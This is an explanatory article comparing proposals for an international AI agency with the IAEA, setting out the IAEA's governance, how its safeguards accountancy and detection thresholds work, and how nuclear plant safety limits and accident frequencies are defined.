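# International agencies for governing advanced AI compared with nuclear safeguards

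## What does the IAEA do, and why do people want one for AI?

The proposed "IAEA for AI" is an intergovernmental body that would set rules for the most powerful AI systems and check whether companies and states follow them. The name comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in Vienna whose inspectors check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. In May 2023, the leaders of the AI company OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, brought the idea to wide attention with *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke in favour of it three weeks later.

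People compare AI to nuclear technology because both have peaceful and military uses, both could do harm far beyond the country that builds them, and rival powers compete over both. The IAEA has almost seventy years of experience with nuclear technology, and supporters of the proposal want a similar agency for AI. But the IAEA does a good deal besides inspection, and people who ask for "an IAEA" for AI do not always want the same functions.

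### The agency's three jobs

In his "Atoms for Peace" address to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international body to regulate nuclear power and spread its benefits. The IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, came into force on 29 July 1957. The agency now has 182 member states, and in 2022 it had about 2,550 staff.

Three of the IAEA's six departments promote peaceful nuclear technology. Their staff advise governments on nuclear power, supply equipment and experts, and apply radiation and isotopes to farming, water and medicine. Since 2004 a cancer programme has helped developing countries set up radiotherapy. Review teams have visited Indonesia, Jordan, Thailand and Vietnam to help them prepare for nuclear power.

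The IAEA also writes safety standards, including standards for radiation protection and where to build reactors. This work grew after the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, though from a small base. In 2011, safety accounted for 8.9 percent of the IAEA's €352 million regular budget. States decide whether to adopt the standards, and the IAEA can require them only in its own operations and in projects it assists.

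Most people who mention the IAEA are thinking of its safeguards, a system of accounting, inspection and analysis for checking that nuclear material and facilities are not used in weapons programmes. The Statute let the agency apply safeguards to material and equipment it had supplied, and to other activities if a state asked. The earliest guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which favours an AI agency and finds the slow start encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 then required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Inspectors judge missing material against a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a bomb.

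Member states meet once a year as the General Conference, where each has one vote. The Board of Governors, a group of 35 states that usually meets five times a year, makes most of the decisions. The outgoing Board picks the members most advanced in nuclear technology, both worldwide and in each region, and the General Conference elects another 22 for geographic balance. If an AI agency also reserved seats for the most advanced states, the US and China would in practice sit on its board every year. No state has a veto on the IAEA Board. Most questions need a simple majority, and the budget needs two-thirds.

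The Board appoints the Director General, with the General Conference's approval. The Director General heads the Secretariat, which employs the inspectors. Rafael Grossi of Argentina has held the post since December 2019.

The IAEA is independent of the UN but reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council. If a state breaks a safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board can withdraw technical help and report the state to the Council, but only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country. Any of the Council's five permanent members (the US, Russia, the UK, France and China) can veto sanctions, and these are also the five states that the NPT recognises as having nuclear weapons. An AI agency that relied on the Council for enforcement would therefore have little power over the US or China, where most of the leading AI developers are.

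### Safety, security and safeguards

Nuclear officials use three similar words for three different problems. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents and harm from radiation. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test and spread radioactive material across Europe. A flawed design and the operators' mistakes caused the explosion, which involved no theft and no attempt to build a bomb.

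Nuclear security means protection against theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts by people with no right to the material. In December 2013, thieves in Mexico stole a truck carrying a cobalt-60 source from a hospital's radiotherapy machine. The authorities recovered the source within days. The state where such a source is located is responsible for guarding it, and the IAEA gives the state advice.

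Safeguards are checks on the state itself. North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974 and left in 1994 after a dispute over inspections. Guards and good engineering would not have helped, because the government under suspicion ran the reactors. Quartz cited the episode in its coverage of OpenAI's proposal as a sign of the trouble an AI regulator could face.

All three problems have counterparts in AI. A malfunctioning system that wrecks a company's records is a safety failure, and the theft of a developer's most powerful model by spies is a security failure. The closest equivalent to a breach of safeguards would be a government or company signing an agreement to limit its AI training and then training a larger model in an undeclared data centre.

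These remedies can also conflict. Engineers prevent accidents by telling one another what went wrong, but guards protect nuclear material by keeping facility layouts and transport routes secret. Similarly, an outside inspector with close access to an AI model for testing is one more person from whom a thief might get it. A proposal for "safety" in general therefore doesn't specify whom the agency would watch or how much they would have to show it.

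### Frontier models, weights, compute and agents

An AI model is a program that learns patterns from data and uses them to produce text, images, computer code or decisions. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Some researchers also include danger in the definition. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, uses "frontier AI" for highly capable models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. A model can meet one definition without meeting the other, since the best model of a given year might be harmless and an older one might be dangerous. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are terms for systems beyond today's frontier. AGI roughly matches human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence exceeds them.

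Model weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that developers adjust to improve a model's outputs as they train it on enormous amounts of data. The finished weights are computer files, and anyone who has the files and enough suitable chips can run the model. An important difference from plutonium is that a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place, so an inspector who takes stock finds nothing missing. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Hatz cites research on AI hardware that found no direct nuclear parallel for such a release.

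Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. For frontier models, the total has 26 digits or more. Calculation on that scale takes thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Many proposals treat compute as the AI equivalent of uranium because chips and power lines are physical objects that an inspector could count. But chips give off no radiation, so a hidden stock of them is harder to detect than a hidden stock of uranium.

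In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), Hassabis, who runs Google's main AI laboratory, named two things that could go wrong with AGI. The first is misuse by "bad actors", including rogue nations. The second is the difficulty of staying in charge of systems as they become more autonomous and "more agent-based". Specialists call this second danger loss of control, meaning that people can no longer steer, constrain or stop the system. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, an email account or the ability to run code, to work through a task in many steps. No person approves each step, so an agent may act on a mistake before anyone can correct it.

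### What each speaker wanted from the IAEA

OpenAI's leaders proposed that any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, should answer to an international authority. The authority would have the power to inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict both deployment and "levels of security". The proposal includes two of the IAEA's three jobs, standards and safeguards, and adds security, but it leaves out the third job, promotion.

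Altman, Brockman and Sutskever propose an agency that would use the method of nuclear safeguards, inspectors with a right of entry, for the aim of nuclear safety, which is to prevent accidents. The IAEA has no such power over reactor safety, and its safety reviewers visit only by invitation. OpenAI's plan would therefore require states to accept compulsory safety inspections for AI, which they have not accepted for nuclear power.

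The agency proposed by OpenAI's leaders would focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave individual countries to decide what an AI may say. Models below the threshold would not need licences or audits. OpenAI's leaders thought that tracking compute and energy use might make the scheme workable. They suggested that companies first adopt some of the future rules voluntarily and that individual countries follow.

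Guterres had a softer institution in mind. At a press briefing on 12 June 2023, he said he would be favourable to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders* (2023). Asked to expand, he praised the IAEA as a "very solid, knowledge-based institution" that also has "some regulatory functions", if limited ones. He put expertise first, which makes his idea closer to the IAEA's technical and standard-setting work than to its inspections. He added that only member states could create such a body.

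Five weeks later, Guterres (2023) went further in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*. He welcomed calls for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science. The new body would help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks, and run internationally agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance". These roles broadly match the IAEA's three jobs. Guterres also gave reasons why AI would be harder to govern than nuclear technology: powerful models were already available to the public, AI tools could move around the world with very little trace, and private companies led the field to a degree that had few parallels in other strategic technologies.

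By 2025 Hassabis was among the most prominent company heads calling for international rules. At the AI summit in Paris that February, he told Axios (2025) that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder to reach. The US and the UK had just refused to sign the summit's statement. Hassabis did not say how an international institution should be designed. In his interview with Perrigo that spring, he asked for international standards on how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them and how people use them. Writing standards is one of the IAEA's jobs, but he did not name the IAEA in either interview, so his remarks support international rules in general more than a nuclear-style inspectorate.

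Hassabis's later proposal moved further from the nuclear model. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the US securities industry regulates its brokers. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) shows that the nuclear comparison was still in use at the UN that autumn.

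### How researchers use the comparison

Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, has done the fullest survey of academic work that draws on nuclear history to give advice about AI. She searched scholarly databases and the web and found 43 studies that met her criteria, which fall into four areas.

Some studies comparing AI with nuclear technology look at the years around the first atomic bomb, when scientists and governments had to decide how to handle a technology that barely existed. Others deal with strategy between rival powers. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which each side holds back from a bid for dominance because its rivals could disable its AI infrastructure. Studies of international institutions and agreements often use the IAEA as a model. The remaining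 studies look at regulation within one country and draw on bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or on the laws that decide who pays after a nuclear accident.

Hatz's survey is better evidence of the variety of nuclear comparisons than of their popularity. She looked only for works that use the nuclear comparison, so her total doesn't show how often researchers prefer a different one. She also left out works that discuss the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory in any depth, which may have excluded some of its critics. She notes that the European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, follow other traditions, such as product-safety law.

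Even in this sample, most authors who analyse an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. They cite the IAEA's own difficulties with enforcement, the speed of AI development, the role of private companies, and the problem of monitoring software that changes quickly and exists in many places. They also see no agreement on the dangers of AI comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* disputes one of these points, holding that most assessments judge the IAEA a remarkable success at building consensus on safeguards and at monitoring.

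Hatz defends the comparison more modestly. She argues that it gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic problems, helps them avoid policies that have failed before, and makes ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history even if AI does not resemble uranium, but they do not show that a copy of the IAEA would work. Hatz reports that many authors would rather combine parts of several institutions.

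Whether an international agency could do for AI what the IAEA does for nuclear material depends on three questions. What counts as compliance and as failure under nuclear safeguards, and do governments agree in any comparable way on which AI activity is unsafe? How does the distinction between civilian and military use determine what inspectors may see, and can anyone draw that distinction for AI? Which designs for an agency have been proposed, and would the leading AI states accept any of them?

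## What do nuclear safeguards count as compliance and as failure?

States without nuclear weapons sign comprehensive safeguards agreements, which put all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities under IAEA safeguards. These agreements follow a model text, INFCIRC/153, that the IAEA's Board approved in April 1971. Paragraph 28 of the model, quoted in full in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995), sets the technical objective. Inspectors aim to achieve "the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or "for purposes unknown", and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. An AI agency that copied safeguards would need an equivalent for each of those terms.

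### Diversion, quantity and time

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary defines diversion as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities, either for nuclear explosives or for purposes unknown. Including unknown purposes makes the inspectors' task easier, because they can establish diversion without finding a weapon if material has left peaceful use and the state will not disclose where it went. The safeguards agreement covers both declared material and material the state has failed to declare, but excludes permitted military uses such as submarine reactors.

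The glossary has a separate term, misuse, for making or processing undeclared material at a declared plant. For example, an operator could secretly put undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor and remove it once some had turned into plutonium. The declared fuel would all still be in place, so counting it would not reveal the misuse.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". It is larger than the critical mass, the minimum that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, because it includes an allowance for material lost in processing and manufacture. The IAEA counts the whole element for plutonium but only uranium-235 for uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that splits most readily, and it makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share. In reactor fuel enriched to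 4 percent, 1,875 kg of uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235.

Whether detection is timely depends on how fast a state could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA estimates a conversion time for each form of material, which is the time needed to turn it into finished metal parts for a bomb. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the corresponding detection goals.

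| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide or other compounds | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide or other compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
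| Low-enriched and natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The quantities and conversion times come from the IAEA's current glossary. The detection goals can vary by state, since the IAEA may extend them where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

The conversion times pessimistically assume that the state already has every plant it needs, its engineers have rehearsed with substitute metals, and the rest of the bomb is built and tested. A state this well prepared could turn plutonium metal into finished bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, so under a one-month detection goal it could finish them before inspectors were due to notice the loss. Cochran and Paine argue that a warning is useful only if detection comes within one to three weeks.

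Paragraph 28 also mentions deterrence, but the IAEA has no measure of it. The glossary describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable" and says it is assumed to rise with the inspectors' ability to detect diversion, so in practice the IAEA plans its work around detection.

### How inspectors check the accounts

Nuclear accountancy works much like stocktaking in a warehouse. The IAEA divides plants into material balance areas. In each one, the operator must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves, and to measure the stock inside when necessary. The operator keeps a ledger of these movements. Periodically, and as a rule once a year at large plants, the operator also takes a physical inventory by measuring what is actually there. The difference between the ledger and the inventory is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

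MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Suppose an area starts with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 850 kg. The ledger then shows 350 kg. If the operator measures 346 kg, the MUF is 4 kg.

At a power reactor, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, because the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count. Plants that handle material in bulk, as powders, liquids or gases, almost never get a MUF of zero, because scales and chemical analyses are slightly inaccurate, powder sticks to equipment, and some plutonium goes out with the waste. The MUF can even be negative, which means the operator has measured more material than the ledger shows.

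Inspectors compare the material unaccounted for (MUF) with its standard deviation, which they calculate by combining the errors of all the measurements behind it. The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects at each type of plant when the operator closes a material balance: 0.2 percent at an enrichment plant, 0.5 percent at a plant that makes plutonium into fuel, and 1 percent at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. The figure is 4 percent for stored scrap and 25 percent for stored waste. Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error, such as that from a badly calibrated scale.

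All of this assumes that the operator is honest, so inspectors also take measurements of their own. They can't measure everything, and choose containers at random. The glossary gives a formula for how many to choose:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

The number of containers inspectors must check depends on how many there are, what chance of missing a diversion the IAEA is willing to accept, and how many containers someone would have to empty to collect one significant quantity. Take a store of 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Someone who wanted 8 kg, which is one significant quantity, would have to empty four. Inspectors must check 44 containers for a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the four, or 16 for a 50 percent chance.

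A quick check for radiation can catch a diverter who empties whole containers, but if the diverter takes a little from each, inspectors need precise measurements. The diverter can also keep truthful records and list the loss as material unaccounted for (MUF), hoping it will pass for measurement error. A plant that is missing material can also borrow some from another plant on the day of the inspection. To counter borrowing, the IAEA inspects both plants at the same time or arrives at short notice on a random date.

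### A plant with 8,000 kg of plutonium

This system is hardest to apply at bulk plants. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and closes its material balance once annually, the expected uncertainty of 1 percent gives a standard deviation of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Even if nobody has taken anything, the MUF will be more than 80 kg above or below zero in about one year out of three. Inspectors therefore have to choose a level above which they will treat a shortfall as an alarm. If they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the errors follow a normal distribution, that level is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg.

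Now suppose that someone removes plutonium. The MUF will scatter around the amount removed, again with a standard deviation of 80 kg. For it to pass the alarm level 95 percent of the time, the loss must be a further 1.645 standard deviations above that level:

(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

The smallest loss that this balance reliably detects is therefore about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. A loss of 132 kg has an even chance of raising the alarm, while a loss of 8 kg raises it about 6 percent of the time, hardly more often than no loss at all. To detect a loss of 8 kg as reliably as one of 263 kg, the operator would have to reduce the standard deviation to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of the year's plutonium.

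The smallest detectable loss also depends on the chosen false-alarm rate and detection probability. Lyman traces the 5 percent false-alarm rate and a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent to guidelines that an IAEA advisory group set in the 1970s. The glossary gives 1 percent as a typical false-alarm rate today. At that rate, the smallest loss detectable at the same plant with 95 percent probability rises to about 318 kg. Lyman would instead accept more false alarms for a better chance of catching a real diversion, as people have done at airports since the attacks of September 2001.

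These numbers are close to those of a real plant. Lyman reports that in 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the same formula to the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan and got 246 kg. The IAEA knew about the problem, and for a time it applied a looser standard to such plants, based on what their measurements could achieve. By 1991 the agency had dropped this standard from its criteria. Lyman notes that some people saw the change as a tightening of the rules, but he suspects that it also hid an embarrassing weakness. Dropping the standard did not make the measurements more accurate.

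### More frequent balances, seals and cameras

One response is to close the accounts more often. If the plant in the example closed a balance every month, each balance would cover about 667 kg of plutonium. One standard deviation would be 6.7 kg, and the smallest loss reliably detected in a single month would be about 22 kg, or just under three significant quantities. A loss would also be detected much sooner, whereas an annual balance can't meet a goal of detection within one month.

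A diverter could still take a little each month. To catch this, inspectors add up the monthly results. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the smallest loss reliably detected over the year is about 76 kg. But if the errors all come from one badly calibrated instrument, they add up, and the figure returns to 263 kg. The calculation also leaves out the plutonium in tanks and pipes, which staff at a running plant often have to estimate.

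The IAEA calls this kind of system near real time accountancy. The operator keeps detailed, constantly updated records of stocks and movements and shares them with inspectors. Experience at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, suggests some caution about it. In 2001 officials from the plant's operator, BNFL, and from Euratom, the European safeguards authority, described the system there as fully operational. A broken pipe later leaked 83 cubic metres of solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for about eight months. Safeguards staff did give the first warning, in March 2005, when they saw that their figures didn't match. BNFL's own review then described its accounts as unsuited to tracking material in anything like real time. Lyman concludes that the 2001 claim was a bluff.

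The other response is to watch the material as well as measure it. Containment means walls, containers and other structures that keep people from getting at the material unnoticed, and surveillance means observation by inspectors or by recording devices such as cameras. Inspectors can seal a container after measuring its contents. Some seals are single-use devices with unique markings, while others have a fibre-optic loop and an electronic circuit that logs each opening and closing. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. Radiation detectors at doorways register nuclear material leaving, and where the state agrees, equipment can send its data directly to IAEA headquarters.

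Cameras and detectors make a real difference at a large reprocessing plant, because someone who took 8 kg of plutonium would have little to fear from the annual balance but would still have to carry it past them. It is hard to say how much this improves the odds of detection, because nobody can express a camera's performance in kilograms. Cochran and Paine warn that such measures do not guarantee detection if the plant's own operators plan the diversion carefully. The approach is also somewhat circular, since a broken seal or a gap in the footage doesn't prove that anything is missing, and the IAEA's own rules have inspectors settle the matter by measuring the material. That is easy for a sealed container, but measuring a plant full of plutonium solution brings back the annual balance's standard deviation of 80 kg.

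### Is eight kilograms too much?

Cochran and Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, argue that the IAEA has also set its significant quantities far too high. In August 1994 they called for an eightfold cut, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Cochran and Paine begin their case with the Nagasaki bomb, which contained 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. They estimate that the same 1945 design with only 3 kg would have produced about 1,000 tons. In 1951 the US tested bombs with roughly 1 to 2 kg of plutonium, or 5 to 6 kg of highly enriched uranium, and got explosions of about that size. Cochran and Paine estimate that a good modern design needs 1 kg of plutonium for a 1,000-ton explosion. US rules for domestic plants are also stricter than the IAEA's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission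 requires its highest level of protection for 2 kg or more of plutonium or 5 kg or more of uranium-235.

According to Cochran and Paine, the IAEA explained that its values came from an expert advisory group and refer to a state's first nuclear explosive, including the material the state would lose in manufacture. The IAEA accepted that the nuclear-weapon states could make do with less, but treated their "highly sophisticated techniques" as special cases. It cited a 1967 UN document for the amounts themselves. Cochran and Paine also mention less technical reasons, namely that money for safeguards was short and that some plants could not meet even the existing standard.

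Cochran and Paine have the stronger argument on the physics. An allowance for losses might explain the gap between 6.1 kg and 8 kg, but it doesn't explain well the gap between 8 kg and the 4 kg that US officials are allowed to acknowledge publicly as enough for a weapon. Safeguards also apply to countries with experienced engineers, such as Japan and Germany. The IAEA may have partly conceded the point. Cochran and Paine's appendices list a *Wall Street Journal* story of 23 August 1994 headlined "IAEA Says Its Plutonium Threshold For Making Nuclear Bombs Is Too High". However, the 2022 glossary still has the values they criticized.

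Cutting the significant quantity from 8 kg to 1 kg would have very different effects at different sites. At the plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would still be 263 kg, but that would now equal 263 significant quantities instead of 33. In the store of 100 containers, a diverter would need to empty only one to get 1 kg, so inspectors would have to check 90 containers instead of 44 to have the same 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion.

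Cochran and Paine give the example of a small fuel plant that handles 700 kg of plutonium a year, of which about 15 kg gets stuck in the equipment. Staff can measure the stuck plutonium to within 10 percent. Under the present rule, the uncertainty would cause serious concern only after about five years, when it approached 8 kg. With a 1 kg limit, it would be too large within the first year, and the IAEA would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out. That would give earlier warning, but at considerable cost to the operator and the IAEA's budget. The dispute is partly about physics and partly about how much inspection states will pay for and accept.

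### What the IAEA can conclude about a state

Inspectors class a large amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) as a possible anomaly, like blocked access or a tampered seal, and ask the state to explain. A large MUF is not in itself a breach of the agreement.

Accounting for missing material can take years. By 1994, a Japanese plant at Tokai that made fuel from plutonium had about 69 kg unaccounted for, more than eight times the 8 kg that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. The operator believed that powder had stuck inside its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. It could measure this powder only to within about 15 percent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken 8 kg. The IAEA wanted the gloveboxes cut open, but the operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on the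 clean-out and new equipment, and by November 1996 had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg.

Lyman argues that the IAEA is too reluctant to treat discrepancies of this kind as violations. He is right that the response was far too slow, given the goal of one month. But most of the missing plutonium turned out to be in the plant, and treating every large discrepancy as a violation would have put Japan in breach because plutonium dust had collected in its equipment.

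Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state with a safeguards agreement in force. The basic conclusion is that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It covers diversion of declared material, but not whether the state has a secret plant.

The stronger result is the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA can draw it only for a state that also has an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more places. The IAEA must have found no indication of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. It drew the first broader conclusion in 1999. A broader conclusion benefits the state because the IAEA can then reduce its inspections at some of the state's plants. The conclusion is still a judgment based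 on the absence of contrary evidence, and the IAEA acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible.

In 2024, the latest year with a full breakdown, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and reached some conclusion for 175 of them, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*.

| Result for 2024 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
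| Declared material remained in peaceful activities; the search for undeclared material continues under an Additional Protocol | 61 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities; no Additional Protocol in force | 31 |
| Narrower conclusion about selected facilities or items (the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel and Pakistan) | 8 |
| No conclusion | 15 |

The IAEA draws no conclusion for the 15 states because they still use an old version of the small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual checks and which the agency no longer considers a sufficient basis for any conclusion. These states have little or no nuclear material and are not under suspicion. Another three members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no safeguards agreement in force in 2024, though Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force. In a 2026 statement to the IAEA's Board, the EU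 again counted 75 states with the broader conclusion, and 63 with an Additional Protocol that were still being evaluated. More states are accepting the Additional Protocol's stronger inspections, but the number with the broader conclusion has not grown.

The Board, rather than the inspectors, decides two other results, both rare. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, it can find that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. This finding doesn't require proof that the state diverted anything. The Board must weigh how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable chance to supply more. It may then report the state to the UN Security Council. This removes much of the benefit of keeping inspectors out, because the state can't rely on their lack of evidence. When the Board asked about the IAEA's ability to verify non-diversion in Iran,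 the Director General replied in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

The most serious result is a finding of non-compliance under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute. This covers any violation of the safeguards agreement, including hidden facilities and false reports as well as diversion. The Board calls on the state to remedy the violation and must report it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Neither paragraph 19 nor Article XII.C sets a minimum quantity of material, so the Board could find a state in non-compliance for hiding a few grams of uranium. It made no such finding against Japan over 69 kg of unexplained plutonium at Tokai.

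## What counts as safe operation and as an accident at a nuclear plant?

Three reactors melted down at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami then flooded the emergency diesel generators. Without power for the cooling pumps, the fuel overheated. Japan was in good standing at the time with the IAEA's safeguards inspectors, who don't check whether a plant's generators are out of reach of a tsunami. Nobody had diverted any uranium or plutonium, and for several years the IAEA had drawn its broader conclusion about Japan, the best result a state can get.

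An operator could run a reactor without a fault and still hand its plutonium to a weapons programme. Nuclear engineers therefore define safe operation separately from safeguards, and different officials enforce each.

### Limits on a running reactor

Each plant has a written set of operational limits and conditions. The IAEA's 2022 guide, *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*, treats the safety limits as the outer boundary. These are mostly maximum temperatures for the fuel and its cladding (the metal tubes around it) and a maximum pressure for the coolant. If a reactor exceeds one, the staff should shut it down and restart it only after an evaluation and formal approval. Protective systems are set to act before the reactor reaches a safety limit, for example by shutting it down automatically. The limits for normal operation are tighter still.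 The staff must also carry out regular tests and follow written instructions for dealing with any deviation.

The guide recommends basing the limits on values that staff can measure directly, and wording each limit so that staff can tell whether it has been breached. If the staff no longer understand what the reactor is doing, they should bring it to a safe state without delay. Engineers derive the limits from a safety analysis of each plant, so they can differ between reactors, whereas a significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg everywhere.

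### Defence in depth and design-basis accidents

Equipment and people sometimes fail, so designers provide several layers of protection, each meant to work if the one before it fails. This is called defence in depth. Careful design and maintenance keep faults rare, and control systems correct most that occur. Emergency cooling deals with accidents, a containment building holds in radioactive material if the fuel fails, and evacuation plans protect people nearby if some escapes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires multiple barriers, safety systems, trained staff and continuing tests, according to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk*, and NRC inspectors check all of them.

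To decide how strong the protections must be, designers list the accidents that the plant has to withstand, called design-basis accidents, such as a break in a main cooling pipe. Engineers calculate how each one would unfold under pessimistic assumptions, including further equipment failures. US rules, for example, require the calculation for a loss of coolant to show that the fuel cladding stays below 1,204 °C.

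Some accidents, called "beyond the design basis", are worse than those the main safety systems were designed to handle, often because several things fail at once. Plants have procedures for them, and some have extra equipment. The Fukushima tsunami was higher than the plant's defences allowed for. Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan*, point to a missed chance to strengthen those defences in 2008. They blame a "safety myth", the belief that complying with the rules is enough to make a plant safe.

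### One accident in 10,000 reactor-years

Regulators also use a number for the whole plant, called the core damage frequency. Core damage means harm to the fuel serious enough that the radioactive material it releases could significantly affect public health if that material escaped. Core damage can begin before any fuel melts. At Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, the first melting came about 40 minutes after the first damage.

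The IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999) sets a target for existing plants of less than about one severe core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The target for future plants is no more than one per 100,000 reactor-years. Measures to contain an accident should make large releases of radioactive material at least ten times rarer than core damage.

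No reactor will run for 10,000 years, so the figure is useful mainly for working out the chance of an accident over a shorter time:

P = 1 − e^(−f × n × t)

P is the chance of at least one accident, f is the frequency per reactor-year, n is the number of reactors and t is the number of years. At the target for existing plants, one in 10,000 per reactor-year, a single reactor has a 0.4 percent chance of core damage in 40 years. The IAEA counted 417 reactors in July 2026. If all of them exactly met that target, the world could expect core damage about once every 24 years, with a 34 percent chance in any one decade. At the target for future plants, the average interval would be 240 years.

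Analysts estimate f for a single plant from smaller failures that happen more often, because almost every plant has had no meltdowns to count. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* outlines the method, which starts with an "initiating event", such as a loss of grid power. An event tree then branches according to whether each protective system works or fails. Some branches end in a safe shutdown and others in core damage. For each system, a fault tree traces the combinations of broken parts and human errors that would make it fail.

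Here is one branch with invented figures. A plant loses grid power 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years on average. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start 2 percent of the time. Both fail by coincidence in 0.04 percent of cases (0.02 × 0.02), and a shared cause such as contaminated fuel stops both in another 0.06 percent, for a total of 0.1 percent. The plant also has a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam, and it fails one time in ten. If the core overheats only when all three machines fail, the frequency of this sequence is

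0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 per reactor-year

or 5 in a million. Analysts repeat the calculation for every sequence that ends in core damage and add up the results. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives 3.8 in 100,000 as an example of a total, which works out at one accident in 26,316 reactor-years.

The failure rates come mostly from experience with pumps, valves and generators. The NRC compared the rates in earlier US risk studies with operating records and found them generally consistent. Analysts also update industry-wide rates with a plant's own record.

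### Is the calculated risk too low?

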